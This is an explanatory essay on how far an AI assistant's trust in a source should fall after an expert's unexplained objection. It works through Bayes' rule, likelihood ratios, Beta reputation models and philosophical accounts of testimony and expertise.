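# How Much One Expert's Objection Should Lower an AI System's Trust in a Source

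## What does it mean to trust a source, and what kind of evidence is an objection?

An AI assistant has used one health website to answer several questions about food additives. A toxicologist then tells the assistant that the site is unreliable but gives no reasons. The assistant has to decide how much less to trust the site and what to do about the answers it has already given. Philosophers treat this as a problem of testimony, which concerns what a person may believe on someone else's word. In probability theory, Bayes' rule specifies how far new evidence should move a belief. The website here is the *source*, a term that also covers a person, document, database or other AI agent whose statements a system uses. The toxicologist is the *challenger*, and the claim that the site is unreliable is an *objection*.

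Chatbots that search the web often cite sources that experts could object to. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells as a treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, and 23.4% of the sources were for-profit businesses selling treatments. The share ranged from 0.8% for Grok to 53% for Meta's Llama.

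The same problem comes up in teams of AI agents, where one model often has to combine answers from other models that it cannot check. It also comes up in stored memory, where an objection may never be applied to the conclusions it ought to affect. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated long histories in which an agent recorded, for example, that a software library had passed a security check. The library depended on a signing key. Many sessions later, the agent received a notice that the key was no longer valid, with no mention of the library. Agents that read their memory as a list of separate facts still published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on, although every record had been true when it was written. When the memory also recorded what each verdict depended on, and the histories stated those links alongside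 the verdicts, the figure fell to 0.3%. An assistant that saved its answers about additives without their sources has the same trouble, because it can't tell which answers came from the website the toxicologist objects to.

### Two meanings of trust

Trust in a source can mean the probability that the source is reliable, where a source either is reliable or is not. It can also mean an estimate of the share of the source's statements that are true. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares a prominent model of each kind. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model (2003), a reliable source is always right, an unreliable one answers at random, and the hearer does not know which kind the source is. In Erik Olsson's model (2011), the hearer has a probability distribution over every possible rate of accuracy, from always right to always wrong, and uses its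 average. Experiments on language models often give reliability as a share. For example, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a prompt in which 95% or 55% of a source's earlier reports had proved accurate.

The two numbers can differ for the same source. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.80 to the health site being reliable. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, if an unreliable source is right half the time by chance, the assistant should expect 90% of the site's statements to be true (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90).

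They also imply different patterns of error. If the site is either always right or right half the time, there is a 10% chance that at least two of any three answers are wrong. If the assistant instead knows that the site is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, that chance is about 3%. The expected accuracy is the same, but errors cluster in the first case, so an objection to the site is evidence about all three answers. From here on, *trust* means the probability that the source is reliable, unless noted otherwise.

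Either number should be specific to a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends, who are very reliable about what music they like but may be much less reliable about politics. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) note in *Σ-Mem* that AI agents vary in the same way, since an agent that is good at mathematics may fail at answering questions from retrieved documents. Their system therefore keeps a separate record for each agent. Whenever the right answer becomes known, the system stores whether the agent was correct, along with a numerical description of the question. The agent's score on a new question then depends mostly on how it did on similar ones. In one test where the reliable agent changed, this raised a small coordinating model's score from 46% to 71%.

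In the stem-cell study, for example, 17.3% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that nobody had asked about. The researchers suspect that the clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in search results. Such a clinic could be accurate about its own appointments but worthless as a source on stem cells. By the same reasoning, a toxicologist's verdict on a health site is probably good evidence about its pages on additives but weaker evidence about its pages on sleep.

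### Odds, likelihood ratios and calibration

Updating is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone walking to a friend's house in the evening thinks there is a 75% chance that the friend is home, so the odds are 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1. The front window is dark, which happens on 20% of evenings when the friend is home and 80% of evenings when the friend is out. Dividing 0.20 by 0.80 gives the *likelihood ratio*, 1/4. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 3/4, which is a probability of about 43%.

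In this calculation, the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the friend left the window dark on 80% of evenings whether in or out, the ratio would be 1, and a dark window would be no evidence of whether the friend was home. The likelihood ratio of an objection is the probability of getting that objection if the source is reliable, divided by the probability of getting it if the source is unreliable. An objection with a ratio below 1 lowers trust in the source.

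*Log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, turn the multiplication into addition. Odds of 3 become 1.10, the ratio of 1/4 becomes −1.39, and the sum is −0.29, the logarithm of 3/4. If the friend's car is also missing, and that clue has a ratio of 1/2, it adds −0.69, and the chance that the friend is in drops to 27%. You can add clues this way only if they are independent, meaning that once you know whether the friend is in, knowing that the window is dark doesn't change how likely the car is to be missing.

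Any such method needs a check against outcomes. A system is *calibrated* if, of all the sources to which it gives 0.80, about 80% turn out to be reliable. But a system could be calibrated without telling good sources from bad, simply by giving every source the average rate. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which Merdes and colleagues use to grade their simulated hearers, is more demanding. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the source is reliable and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and a system that gave 1 to every reliable source and 0 to every unreliable one would score 0. A system that gives 0.80 scores 0.04 when the source proves reliable and 0.64 when it doesn't, so if 80% of the sources are reliable, its average is 0.16. If it gave the same sources 0.95, its average would be about 0.18.

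### Undercutting and rebutting

The toxicologist has not told the assistant that any particular answer is wrong. The relevant distinction, between rebutting and undercutting evidence, comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who drew it in the 1970s. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) starts with an inconclusive reason to believe something. *Rebutting* evidence is a reason to deny the conclusion, and *undercutting* evidence is a reason to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an object looks red. If you learn that red lights are shining on it, you lose your reason to think it is red, but you gain no reason to think it isn't, because red things also look red in red light.

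The objection "This site is unreliable" undercuts the answers drawn from the site, while "This additive does not damage the liver" rebuts one of them. A rebuttal can also lower the probability of a claim further. Suppose the assistant gave the claim of liver damage a probability of 0.50 before reading the site. With trust in the site at 0.80, the Bovens and Hartmann model raises that probability to 0.90 once the assistant has read the claim there. An objection that destroyed all trust in the site would return the probability to 0.50, and no lower. If a toxicologist who is right about such claims 95% of the time denies the claim itself, the odds fall from 9 to about 0.47, and the probability from 0.90 to 0.32.

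*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) tests language models on the rebutting case, in which a speaker who is right with probability r asserts the opposite of the model's answer. The model should switch only if r is greater than its prior confidence in that answer. When r = 0.5, the speaker's assertion provides no evidence either way.

The floor at 0.50 holds if "unreliable" means uninformative, because the objection then only removes support. Olsson's model also allows for a source that is wrong more often than right, and learning that a site was of that kind would be a reason to believe the opposite of what it published. Whether an objection undercuts or rebuts depends on which belief is at issue. The toxicologist's objection undercuts the claim about the additive, but it directly rebuts the belief that the site is reliable, and the assistant's trust is the probability it assigns to that second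 belief.

Language models can easily confuse losing a reason for an answer with gaining a reason against it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. The models chose correctly every time. After the researchers withdrew the priority, the models were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score and the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate also had the highest score and the answer should have stayed the same. Letting them reason briefly first raised the latter figure to 74.5%. These were small models, of at most 32 billion parameters, on an artificial task, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. This is still the mistake to watch for in the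 toxicologist's case, since an answer about additives may have other support that the objection does not affect.

### Two speakers to judge

An objection is itself testimony, so the assistant has to decide how far to believe the toxicologist's criticism of the site as well as the site's claims about additives.

People seem to judge speaker and message together. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people judge a claim partly by who makes it, and also adjust their opinion of the speaker according to how expected the claim is. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* extends the idea by splitting reliability into bias and expertise. The Bovens and Hartmann model gives the same two-way pattern. For example, if a hearer's trust in a speaker is 0.80 and the speaker makes a claim the hearer thought only 10%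 likely, the claim's probability rises to 0.50 and trust in the speaker falls to 0.44. Likewise, the assistant thought the site was probably fine, so the toxicologist's objection is mildly surprising. If the assistant has no firm record of the toxicologist's accuracy, it should trust the site less and the toxicologist a little less too.

Judging the objection gets harder if the site's owners reply that the toxicologist is the unreliable one. In an example of Pollock's, Jones and Smith each call the other untrustworthy. If the two have equal standing, Pollock's theory accepts neither accusation. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) defends this restraint against the view that a reasoner may simply pick a side. A doctor with equal evidence for two diseases should not choose between them at random, because treating the wrong one might be worse than waiting. When trust is expressed as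 a probability, the standoff is rarely so complete, because the hearer usually trusted one speaker more to begin with.

Philosophers have long disagreed about where that starting trust comes from. They agree that people need testimony, and Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume as saying that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. They disagree about whether testimony deserves belief by default. Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, who look back to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason to doubt it.

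If we may trust speakers by default, it seems we may believe a random blogger. But requiring independent reasons first seems to mean that a traveller in a new country cannot accept a stranger's directions to the hotel, and that a three-year-old cannot learn anything from a parent. Some philosophers hold a middle view, that the hearer needs only modest reasons, provided the speaker really is reliable.

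The two views disagree about an objection given without reasons. If testimony deserves belief by default, the assistant may believe the toxicologist unless it has a reason for doubt, such as the site's long record of accurate pages. Believing the toxicologist then gives it a reason to stop relying on the site. If testimony needs independent support, the assistant should give no weight to a bare objection from an unknown toxicologist until it has grounds for thinking that this person judges websites well. A job title in an email signature is also testimony, so it needs support too. An AI system would have difficulty meeting this standard because nearly everything it has learned is text that other people wrote. In this respect it is more like the three-year-old than the traveller.

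Much of the disagreement can be restated as a question about how likely an unknown source is to be right. *Knowledge through social networks* suggests that a hearer might assume a probability of about 0.66, on the grounds that people would not bother to communicate if they were not right more often than wrong. Applied to an unknown challenger, that figure gives a likelihood ratio of 0.34/0.66, which roughly halves the odds that the site is reliable. A hearer with no initial trust in the challenger would use 0.5, giving a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Restating the disagreement doesn't settle who is right, and Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the models they tested solves the problem of how trust in testimony gets started.

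A track record makes the default matter much less. Suppose the assistant looks up the toxicologist's past verdicts on sources whose quality later became clear, and finds objections to 60% of the unreliable sources (the *hit rate*) and 20% of the reliable ones (the *false-alarm rate*). The assistant can then apply Bayes' rule using only these two rates and its starting trust of 0.80.

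## How far does Bayes' rule say a single objection should move trust?

Suppose the assistant sends the toxicologist 100 health websites like the one it has been using, and 80 of them are reliable. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the toxicologist would object to 12 of the 20 unreliable sites and 16 of the 80 reliable ones, or 28 sites in total. If the assistant knows only that its own site is among those 28, its trust should be 16/28, or about 0.57.

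The same reasoning gives a formula for any starting point. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a source is reliable, given an objection, is trust times the false-alarm rate, divided by the overall probability of an objection. The probability that the source is unreliable is (1 − trust) times the hit rate, divided by the same quantity. If you divide the first by the second, the overall probability cancels and leaves

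new odds = old odds × (false-alarm rate / hit rate)

Trust of 0.80 means odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.60, or 1/3, so the new odds are 4/3 and the new trust is 4/7, which is 0.57 again.

The site is still more likely to be reliable than not, even though the toxicologist is three times as likely to flag an unreliable site as a reliable one, because reliable sites were four times as common to begin with. Trust would fall below one half only if the likelihood ratio were under 1/4. With the same hit rate, that means a false-alarm rate below 15%.

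The fall of 0.23 depends on the starting trust of 0.80. The same objection lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.25, from 0.95 to 0.86 and from 0.99 to 0.97. Each of these changes subtracts 1.10 from the log-odds, but that lowers trust less when it starts near 1.

All this assumes the assistant has the two rates right. *Knowledge through social networks* gives the example of a new pregnancy test, whose makers measure its hit and false-positive rates by checking results against eventual pregnancies. With the correct rates, no other way of updating has a lower expected Brier score. A hearer with slightly wrong rates will still converge on the truth if it has plenty of independent evidence and is right about which way each piece points, but a single objection leaves the error uncorrected. If the toxicologist's real false-alarm rate were 30%, for example, the ratio would be 1/2, and trust should have fallen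 only to 0.67.

### When the challenger looks and does not object

The toxicologist does not object to 72 of the 100 sites, and 64 of those are reliable. Trust in a site that the toxicologist has examined without objecting should therefore be 64/72, or 0.89. The likelihood ratio of no objection is 0.80/0.40 = 2, which raises the odds that the site is reliable from 4 to 8.

The two results average back to the starting trust of 0.80. An objection, which has a 28% chance, lowers trust to 0.57, and no objection, which has a 72% chance, raises it to 0.89, so the average is 0.28 × 0.57 + 0.72 × 0.89 = 0.80. The average has to match the starting trust because the two groups together make up the original 100 sites. So if the assistant expects, before asking, that the toxicologist's verdict will lower its trust on average, its trust is already too high.

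An assistant can easily overlook the absence of an objection, because no message arrives to report it. Suppose the assistant lowers trust to 0.57 after an objection but leaves it at 0.80 otherwise. Its average trust across the 100 sites is then 0.74, even though 80 of them are reliable, and every further reviewer it treats this way will push the average lower. Its Brier score still improves, from 0.160 without the toxicologist to 0.145, but it would improve further, to 0.140, if the assistant also raised trust when the toxicologist didn't object.

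The toxicologist's silence about a site is evidence only to the extent that they are likely to have examined it. If there is a 50% chance that they did, whether or not the site is reliable, the chance of hearing nothing is 90% for a reliable site and 70% for an unreliable one. The ratio shrinks from 2 to about 1.3, and trust rises only to 0.84. If the chance of an examination is 10%, trust barely moves, to 0.81. Toxicologists have never examined most websites, so the absence of complaints about an obscure site should count for very little.

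Opening fewer sites doesn't weaken an objection. A toxicologist who opens only half the sites objects to 30% of the unreliable ones and 10% of the reliable ones, so the ratio of the second rate to the first is still 1/3. Two challengers' objections can therefore be equally damaging even when one's silence is much more reassuring than the other's.

### When reliability is a matter of degree

So far we have assumed that the site is either reliable or not. In the other sense, trust is an estimate of the site's accuracy, which is the share of its statements that are true.

 

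The assistant doesn't know the source's accuracy, so it spreads its belief over every value from 0 to 1. The *Beta distribution* is a convenient family of such spreads, with two parameters, a and b. The weight on an accuracy of x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1), and the average is a/(a + b). Each statement that proves true adds 1 to a, and each that proves false adds 1 to b. If the assistant starts with a and b both at 1, which makes every accuracy equally likely, and then sees seven true statements and one false one, it ends with a = 8 and b = 2. The source's expected accuracy is then 0.80, and its record is worth 10 observations, including the two from the starting values.

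Some multi-agent systems already keep such records. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the beta reputation system to language models that negotiate with one another. After each episode, the model only counts each counterpart's good and bad actions, and ordinary code turns the counts into a trust score, giving older events less weight. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give every agent a "watchdog" that uses Bayesian estimates to detect and isolate malicious peers.

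To bring in the toxicologist, suppose that the chance of an objection falls in a straight line, from 0.6 for a site that is always wrong to 0.2 for one that is always right. At accuracy x it is 0.6 − 0.4x. With an expected accuracy of 0.80, the overall chance of an objection is 0.28, as before. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each accuracy by the chance of an objection at that accuracy, then rescales the weights. The average becomes

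new expected accuracy = old expected accuracy − 0.4 × variance / 0.28

The variance measures how widely the assistant's belief is spread. For a Beta distribution with an average of 0.80 and a record equivalent to n observations, the variance is 0.16/(n + 1), so expected accuracy falls by about 0.23/(n + 1).

| Record worth | Standard deviation | After an objection | After an examination with no objection |
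|---|---|---|---|
| 0 observations (the limit) | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.889 |
| 2 observations | 0.23 | 0.724 | 0.830 |
| 10 observations | 0.12 | 0.779 | 0.808 |
| 100 observations | 0.04 | 0.798 | 0.801 |

The top row repeats the numbers from the yes-or-no calculation. As the record shrinks towards zero and the average stays at 0.80, the Beta distribution concentrates at 0 and 1, until the only possibilities left are that the site is always wrong or always right. The yes-or-no view is therefore the extreme case in which the assistant has the most left to learn.

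With a record worth 100 observations, by contrast, the site's accuracy almost certainly lies between 0.72 and 0.88. The toxicologist would object 31% of the time to a site with an accuracy of 0.72 and 25% of the time to one with an accuracy of 0.88, so an objection hardly helps to distinguish them.

The straight line also makes the objection weak evidence. The expression 0.6 − 0.4x equals 0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.2 × x, the chance that a toxicologist would object if they picked one statement at random and flagged it 60% of the time if false and 20% if true. The objection therefore can't be stronger evidence than a check of one statement. It lowers expected accuracy by 2/7 as much as finding one definite error on the site would, however long the record.

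That might be about right for a toxicologist who glanced at a page, but it is too weak for one who audited the whole site. Suppose instead that the toxicologist objects to 60% of sites with an accuracy below 0.75 and 20% of the others. With a record worth 10 observations, an objection then lowers the site's expected accuracy from 0.80 to 0.74, and the probability that its accuracy is at least 0.75 from 0.70 to 0.44. With a record worth 100, expected accuracy falls only to about 0.79, but the probability still falls from 0.89 to 0.73. The objection therefore matters much more when an assistant needs the site to meet a standard than when it only needs an estimate of the site's average accuracy.

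The yes-or-no model suits cases where sources fall into distinct kinds and the objection is about which kind a source is, such as a database with invented entries or an agent that an attacker has taken over, because one cause then affects everything the source produces. The Beta model with a long record suits a source whose errors are scattered and whose answers somebody checks, such as a weather service. A long record is poor evidence that a source is still reliable if the source may have changed since, for instance because a website has a new owner, which is a good reason to give old observations less weight.

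The health site is probably closer to the first kind of case. The assistant has used it for several answers, but nobody has checked them, so the site's 0.80 isn't based on a count of true and false statements. If the assistant stored only the number 0.80, it couldn't tell this case from a record of 100 checked answers, so it also needs to store the amount of evidence.

### Random sources and misleading ones

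Counting a source's true and false statements requires knowing which are which. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call this outcome-based updating and contrast it with belief-based updating, in which the hearer judges a source by how well its statements fit what the hearer already believes. The two best-known Bayesian models of testimony are both belief-based, but they model an unreliable source differently.

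In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann describe their model in terms of scientific instruments. A reliable instrument is always right, as before, and an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, a. If a hearer gave a claim probability h before a source asserted it, the probability of that assertion was h if the source is reliable and a if it is unreliable. The assertion therefore multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h/a.

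This explains why an unlikely claim doesn't always count against the speaker. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) gives the example of a fair lottery, where naming the winning ticket doesn't make a witness less credible, even though that ticket was very unlikely to win. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, a witness speaking at random would have been just as unlikely to name that ticket, so h/a is about 1. A site that reports harm everywhere is different, because a is high and h may be low.

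Bovens and Hartmann also show that, oddly, a second favourable report from the same instrument, on a different prediction of a hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis in this model. This happens mostly when the instrument was unlikely to be reliable and tends to give favourable reports when it isn't, and when the predictions are weak tests. The second report then mainly suggests that the instrument gives favourable reports whether or not they are true. Similarly, if a health site finds every additive harmful, readers might suspect that it would do so whatever the evidence, even before a toxicologist objects.

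In *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, Olsson (2011) models a hearer who starts with a distribution over the source's accuracy, often a Beta, and makes two updates after every report. The hearer first updates their belief in the claim as if the source's accuracy were equal to its current average. They then multiply the weight on each possible accuracy x by a factor proportional to x × h + (1 − x) × (1 − h), where h is their belief in the claim before the report. This expression is the chance that a source of accuracy x would have asserted the claim.

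Once expected accuracy falls below one half, a report becomes evidence for its opposite. In one of Olsson's simulated networks, Sherlock Holmes gives Mycroft an expected accuracy of 0.189, so when Mycroft reports that a claim is false, Holmes's belief in it rises from 0.52 to 0.82. In a larger set of simulations, everyone either said what they believed or said what they disbelieved, and listeners started out fairly trusting. Telling the truth raised the average belief in the true answer by 0.292, out of a possible 0.5. Lying also raised it, by 0.098, because listeners gradually worked out who the liars were and took their reports as evidence for the opposite.

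The two models can assign the same probability to a claim but different expected accuracies to its source. When the speaker with trust of 0.80, or an expected accuracy of 0.90, makes a claim the hearer thought only 10% likely, both models raise the claim's probability to 0.50. The speaker's expected accuracy falls to 0.72 in Bovens and Hartmann's model, with a = 0.5, but only to 0.86 in Olsson's, with a record worth 10 observations. The difference again comes from the spread of possible accuracies, which is wider when a source must be either perfect or random than when its record is worth 10 observations.

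Merdes and colleagues simulated both models and found surprising similarities between them, but also some differences that matter. Their main conclusion was that important questions remain open about whether a hearer ought to update the way either model does.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested isolated hearers who each received ten pieces of evidence. Those who updated their trust with Olsson's model were about as accurate as those who assumed a fixed accuracy of 0.66. When the source was very reliable, the updaters did slightly worse. When it was systematically wrong, they mostly failed to notice, although the model allows for such sources. Without outside knowledge, a hearer can't easily tell a source that is always right from one that is always wrong. Updating did help hearers whose starting beliefs were well informed. Merdes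 (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, likewise reports that updating fails in bad conditions but has some advantage when background knowledge is accurate enough.

Olsson's updates also depend on the order of the evidence, which shouldn't matter. Suppose a source says yes, yes and then no about the same claim. The hearer starts with a belief of 0.5 in the claim and a Beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 1 for the source's accuracy. Olsson's updates, applied one report at a time, end with a belief of 0.632. If the no comes first, they end with 0.625. A calculation that tracks the claim and the accuracy together gives 0.60 in either order. Olsson's updates go wrong because they treat the claim and the accuracy as independent at each step, although the earlier reports have linked them. For reasons like this, von Sydow and colleagues describe Olsson's hearers as naive Bayesians.

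Updating trust can cause further problems in groups. In simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, hearers who talked to one another and updated their trust approached the truth fastest at first. But when the evidence was only 66% accurate, similar hearers with fixed trust later overtook them. This happened because some of the updating groups had split into camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view. The three researchers did not fully agree on how to weigh early speed against late error. *Knowledge through social networks* found that even among hearers who never communicated, some of those who updated their trust polarised, while those with fixed trust did not.

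These results are a reason to be wary of letting an assistant judge sources by whether it agrees with them. They apply less to the toxicologist's objection, at least if the hit and false-alarm rates come from past verdicts on sites whose quality later became clear. That update is outcome-based and doesn't depend on whether the assistant finds the site's claims plausible.

### What happens to a claim the source made

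The assistant has told a user that an additive damages the liver, on the word of the site alone. As before, the claim started at 0.5 and an unreliable site would have answered at random, so

belief in the claim = trust + (1 − trust)/2 = (1 + trust)/2

The objection takes this from 0.90 to 0.79, so the claim loses 0.11, half of what the site loses.

How far the objection lowers belief in the claim also depends on what an unreliable site tends to publish. If such a site would call 90% of additives harmful regardless of the facts, the warning was weaker evidence even before the objection, and belief falls from 0.84 to 0.71. If it would do so for only 10%, perhaps because it mostly repeats manufacturers' assurances, the warning is strong evidence, and belief falls only from 0.98 to 0.93.

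The floor of 0.5 is the probability the assistant gave the claim before reading the site, and belief would return to it if trust fell to zero. For a claim that started at 0.1, reading the site raises belief to 0.50 and the objection lowers it to 0.29. The objection still only removes some of the site's support for the claim, but belief falls below 0.5 because the assistant doubted the claim to begin with.

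An objection can push belief in a claim below its starting point if an unreliable source is wrong more often than chance. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) includes a model of a source that either tells the truth or deliberately lies. With a starting probability of 0.5, belief in the claim then equals trust in the source, so the objection lowers belief from 0.80 to 0.57. A challenger with the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate below 15% would lower it to under 0.5. If an unreliable site is right 20% of the time, the objection lowers belief from 0.84 to 0.66, and the challenger would need a false-alarm rate below 9% to bring it under 0.5. The chance rate depends on the question. For multiple-choice questions with four options, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses a Bayesian benchmark in which a hint from a source that is right 25% of the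 time should have no effect, and a hint from a less accurate source should count against the option it names.

Belief in the claim can also fall below its starting point if the objection is evidence about the claim itself. The calculation above assumes that the toxicologist's decision to object depends only on whether the site is reliable. If the toxicologist instead objected after reading the page on this additive and finding it false, the objection partly rebuts the claim. When the toxicologist gives no reason, the assistant can't tell which of these happened, so it has good reason to ask.

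Some objections should lower trust in only one kind of statement a source makes. Haenni and Hartmann describe sources that always say yes when the answer is yes but answer at random when it is no, as some computer tests for prime numbers do. A health site could be like this if it never misses a real danger but also raises false alarms. Learning about the false alarms would then be a reason to trust its warnings less, but not its statements that an additive is safe.

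Independent support affects the result more than any of these details. Suppose a second, unconnected site, also with trust of 0.80, had made the same claim about the liver. Belief in the claim would have been 0.988 before the objection to the first site and 0.971 afterwards.

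## How much does it matter who is objecting?

The toxicologist's objection lowered trust in the health site to 0.57 because the toxicologist flags 60% of unreliable sites and 20% of reliable ones. The same objection from another challenger could have lowered it much further, or not at all. In the table below, the hit rate stays at 60% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Trust after an objection |
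|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/12 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1/3 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 5/6 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.80 |

The challenger in the bottom row flags good and bad sites equally often, so their objection carries no information. An objection from a critic who objects to everything is also uninformative, because that critic's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%.

An expert's prestige matters only as evidence of these two rates. Suppose a famous professor flags 90% of unreliable sites and 45% of reliable ones, while an unknown librarian flags 30% and 3%. The professor catches three times as many unreliable sites, but the professor's objection lowers trust only to 0.67, while the librarian's lowers it to 0.29.

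Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The toxicologist judges 76 of the 100 sites correctly (12 flagged and 64 passed). Somebody who called every site reliable would get 80 right, but their verdicts wouldn't help anyone tell reliable sites from unreliable ones.

The false-alarm rate is hardest to estimate when it is low, which is also when errors matter most. If the true rate is 10% instead of 5%, trust should fall to 0.40 instead of 0.25, whereas the difference between 50% and 55% hardly matters. Suppose the assistant finds that a challenger examined 20 reliable sites and objected to one. Using the observed rate of 5% gives trust of 0.25. Starting with a Beta(1, 1) prior gives an expected rate of 2/22, or 9%, and trust of 0.38.

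### When the hearer is unsure about the challenger

Often the assistant has no track record for the challenger and doesn't know whether they know the subject. Suppose that with probability c the challenger is perfectly informed, and so objects to every unreliable site and no reliable one. Otherwise the challenger objects 30% of the time, whether or not the site is reliable.

If c is 0.7, the challenger is informed in 700 of 1,000 such cases. With 80% of the sites reliable, the challenger objects in 140 of those 700, always correctly. In the other 300, the challenger objects 90 times, to 72 reliable sites and 18 unreliable ones. The site is therefore reliable in 72 of the 230 cases with an objection, so trust falls from 0.80 to 0.31. The challenger is informed in 140 of the 230, so confidence in the challenger also falls, from 0.70 to 0.61. If c is 0.3, trust falls only to 0.62, and confidence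 in the challenger falls from 0.30 to 0.22.

The challenger loses credibility because the assistant expected an uninformed challenger to object more often (30% of the time) than an informed one (20%). If the assistant's initial trust in the site had been only 0.50, it would have expected an informed challenger to object half the time, and the objection would have raised its confidence in the challenger from 0.70 to 0.80.

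An informed challenger never objects to a reliable site, so once the challenger has objected, it can't be true both that the site is reliable and that the challenger is informed. The probabilities of those two claims can therefore add up to at most 1. They started at 0.80 and 0.70, so at least one of them has to fall.

The assistant also needs to remember that the two numbers are linked. If it later learns that the challenger was guessing, its trust in the site should return to 0.80, because 72 of the 90 sites flagged by guesswork were reliable. An assistant that stored 0.31 and 0.61 as separate facts could not work this out.

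Joint updating can also entrench an early mistake, because an assistant that trusts a site too much may come to discount a challenger who is probably informed. Suppose the assistant had wrongly started with trust of 0.99 in the site. The objection would lower that trust only to 0.92, but it would lower confidence in the challenger from 0.70 to 0.07. If the same challenger then objected to a second site, which the assistant trusted at 0.80, trust in that site would fall only to 0.76. It would have fallen to 0.39 if the assistant had started with trust of 0.80 in the first site.

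If three other sites that the challenger flagged turn out to be unreliable, confidence in the challenger recovers to 0.74, and trust in the first site should fall from 0.92 to 0.26. This correction happens only if someone finds out whether the other sites were reliable and the assistant then reassesses the first site.

Two assistants that disagree about a site can also draw opposite conclusions about a challenger from the same objection. The one that gave the site 0.99 ends up with 0.07 confidence in the challenger, and the one that gave it 0.50 ends up with 0.80.

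### How people revise their view of a speaker

People seem to do something similar. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate strangers' reliability from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim each one made. Michael, for example, was described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and he recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the speaker's rating by 0.45 points on average, and surprising ones lowered it by 1.12.

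When the researchers repeated this with 79 people from an online marketplace for small jobs, expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51. Surprising claims lowered it by only 0.20, and the data were compatible with no effect. So the evidence that surprising claims lower a speaker's credibility is weaker than the evidence that expected claims raise it.

A further experiment with 416 people did not mention reliability. Some participants read that Michael had told someone else about the valium, then rated his unrelated claim that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Their ratings were 0.64 points higher when the first claim was expected than when it was surprising. Nobody had shown that the first claim was false, so this is close to the mechanism that left the challenger above with almost no influence. Collins and colleagues point out that people hear surprising claims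 far more often than claims they know to be wrong, so the habit of trusting someone less after a surprising claim could contribute a good deal to polarisation.

The researchers also tested the reverse effect, of a speaker's reliability on how convincing a claim was. In the first sample, a reliable speaker made a claim 1.84 points more convincing, and an unreliable one made it 0.72 points less convincing. The second sample showed the same pattern more strongly. Participants apparently took an unreliable speaker's word as evidence for the opposite. If people treat objections this way, a challenger they look down on could raise their trust in a site by attacking it. That would make sense only if the challenger flagged reliable sites more often than unreliable ones, and a challenger's drug addiction is no reason to think so.

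The experiments used brief descriptions of invented people, and the participants gave ratings, not probabilities. The results are decent evidence of which way people revise their views, but not of whether the revisions were the right size.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson can't judge. He lists five kinds of evidence:

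- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past records

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but can see how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe that the first knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign of expertise, because practice in debating also produces them. They are weaker still when the challenger is a language model, which can write fluently about almost anything.

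Agreement from other experts helps only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first one been wrong. A guru's followers would agree either way, so adding more of them adds no evidence. In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, since the people who award them check that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A degree in toxicology is therefore evidence that the challenger knows toxicology, but much weaker evidence about how often they object to reliable websites.

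When discussing interests, Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

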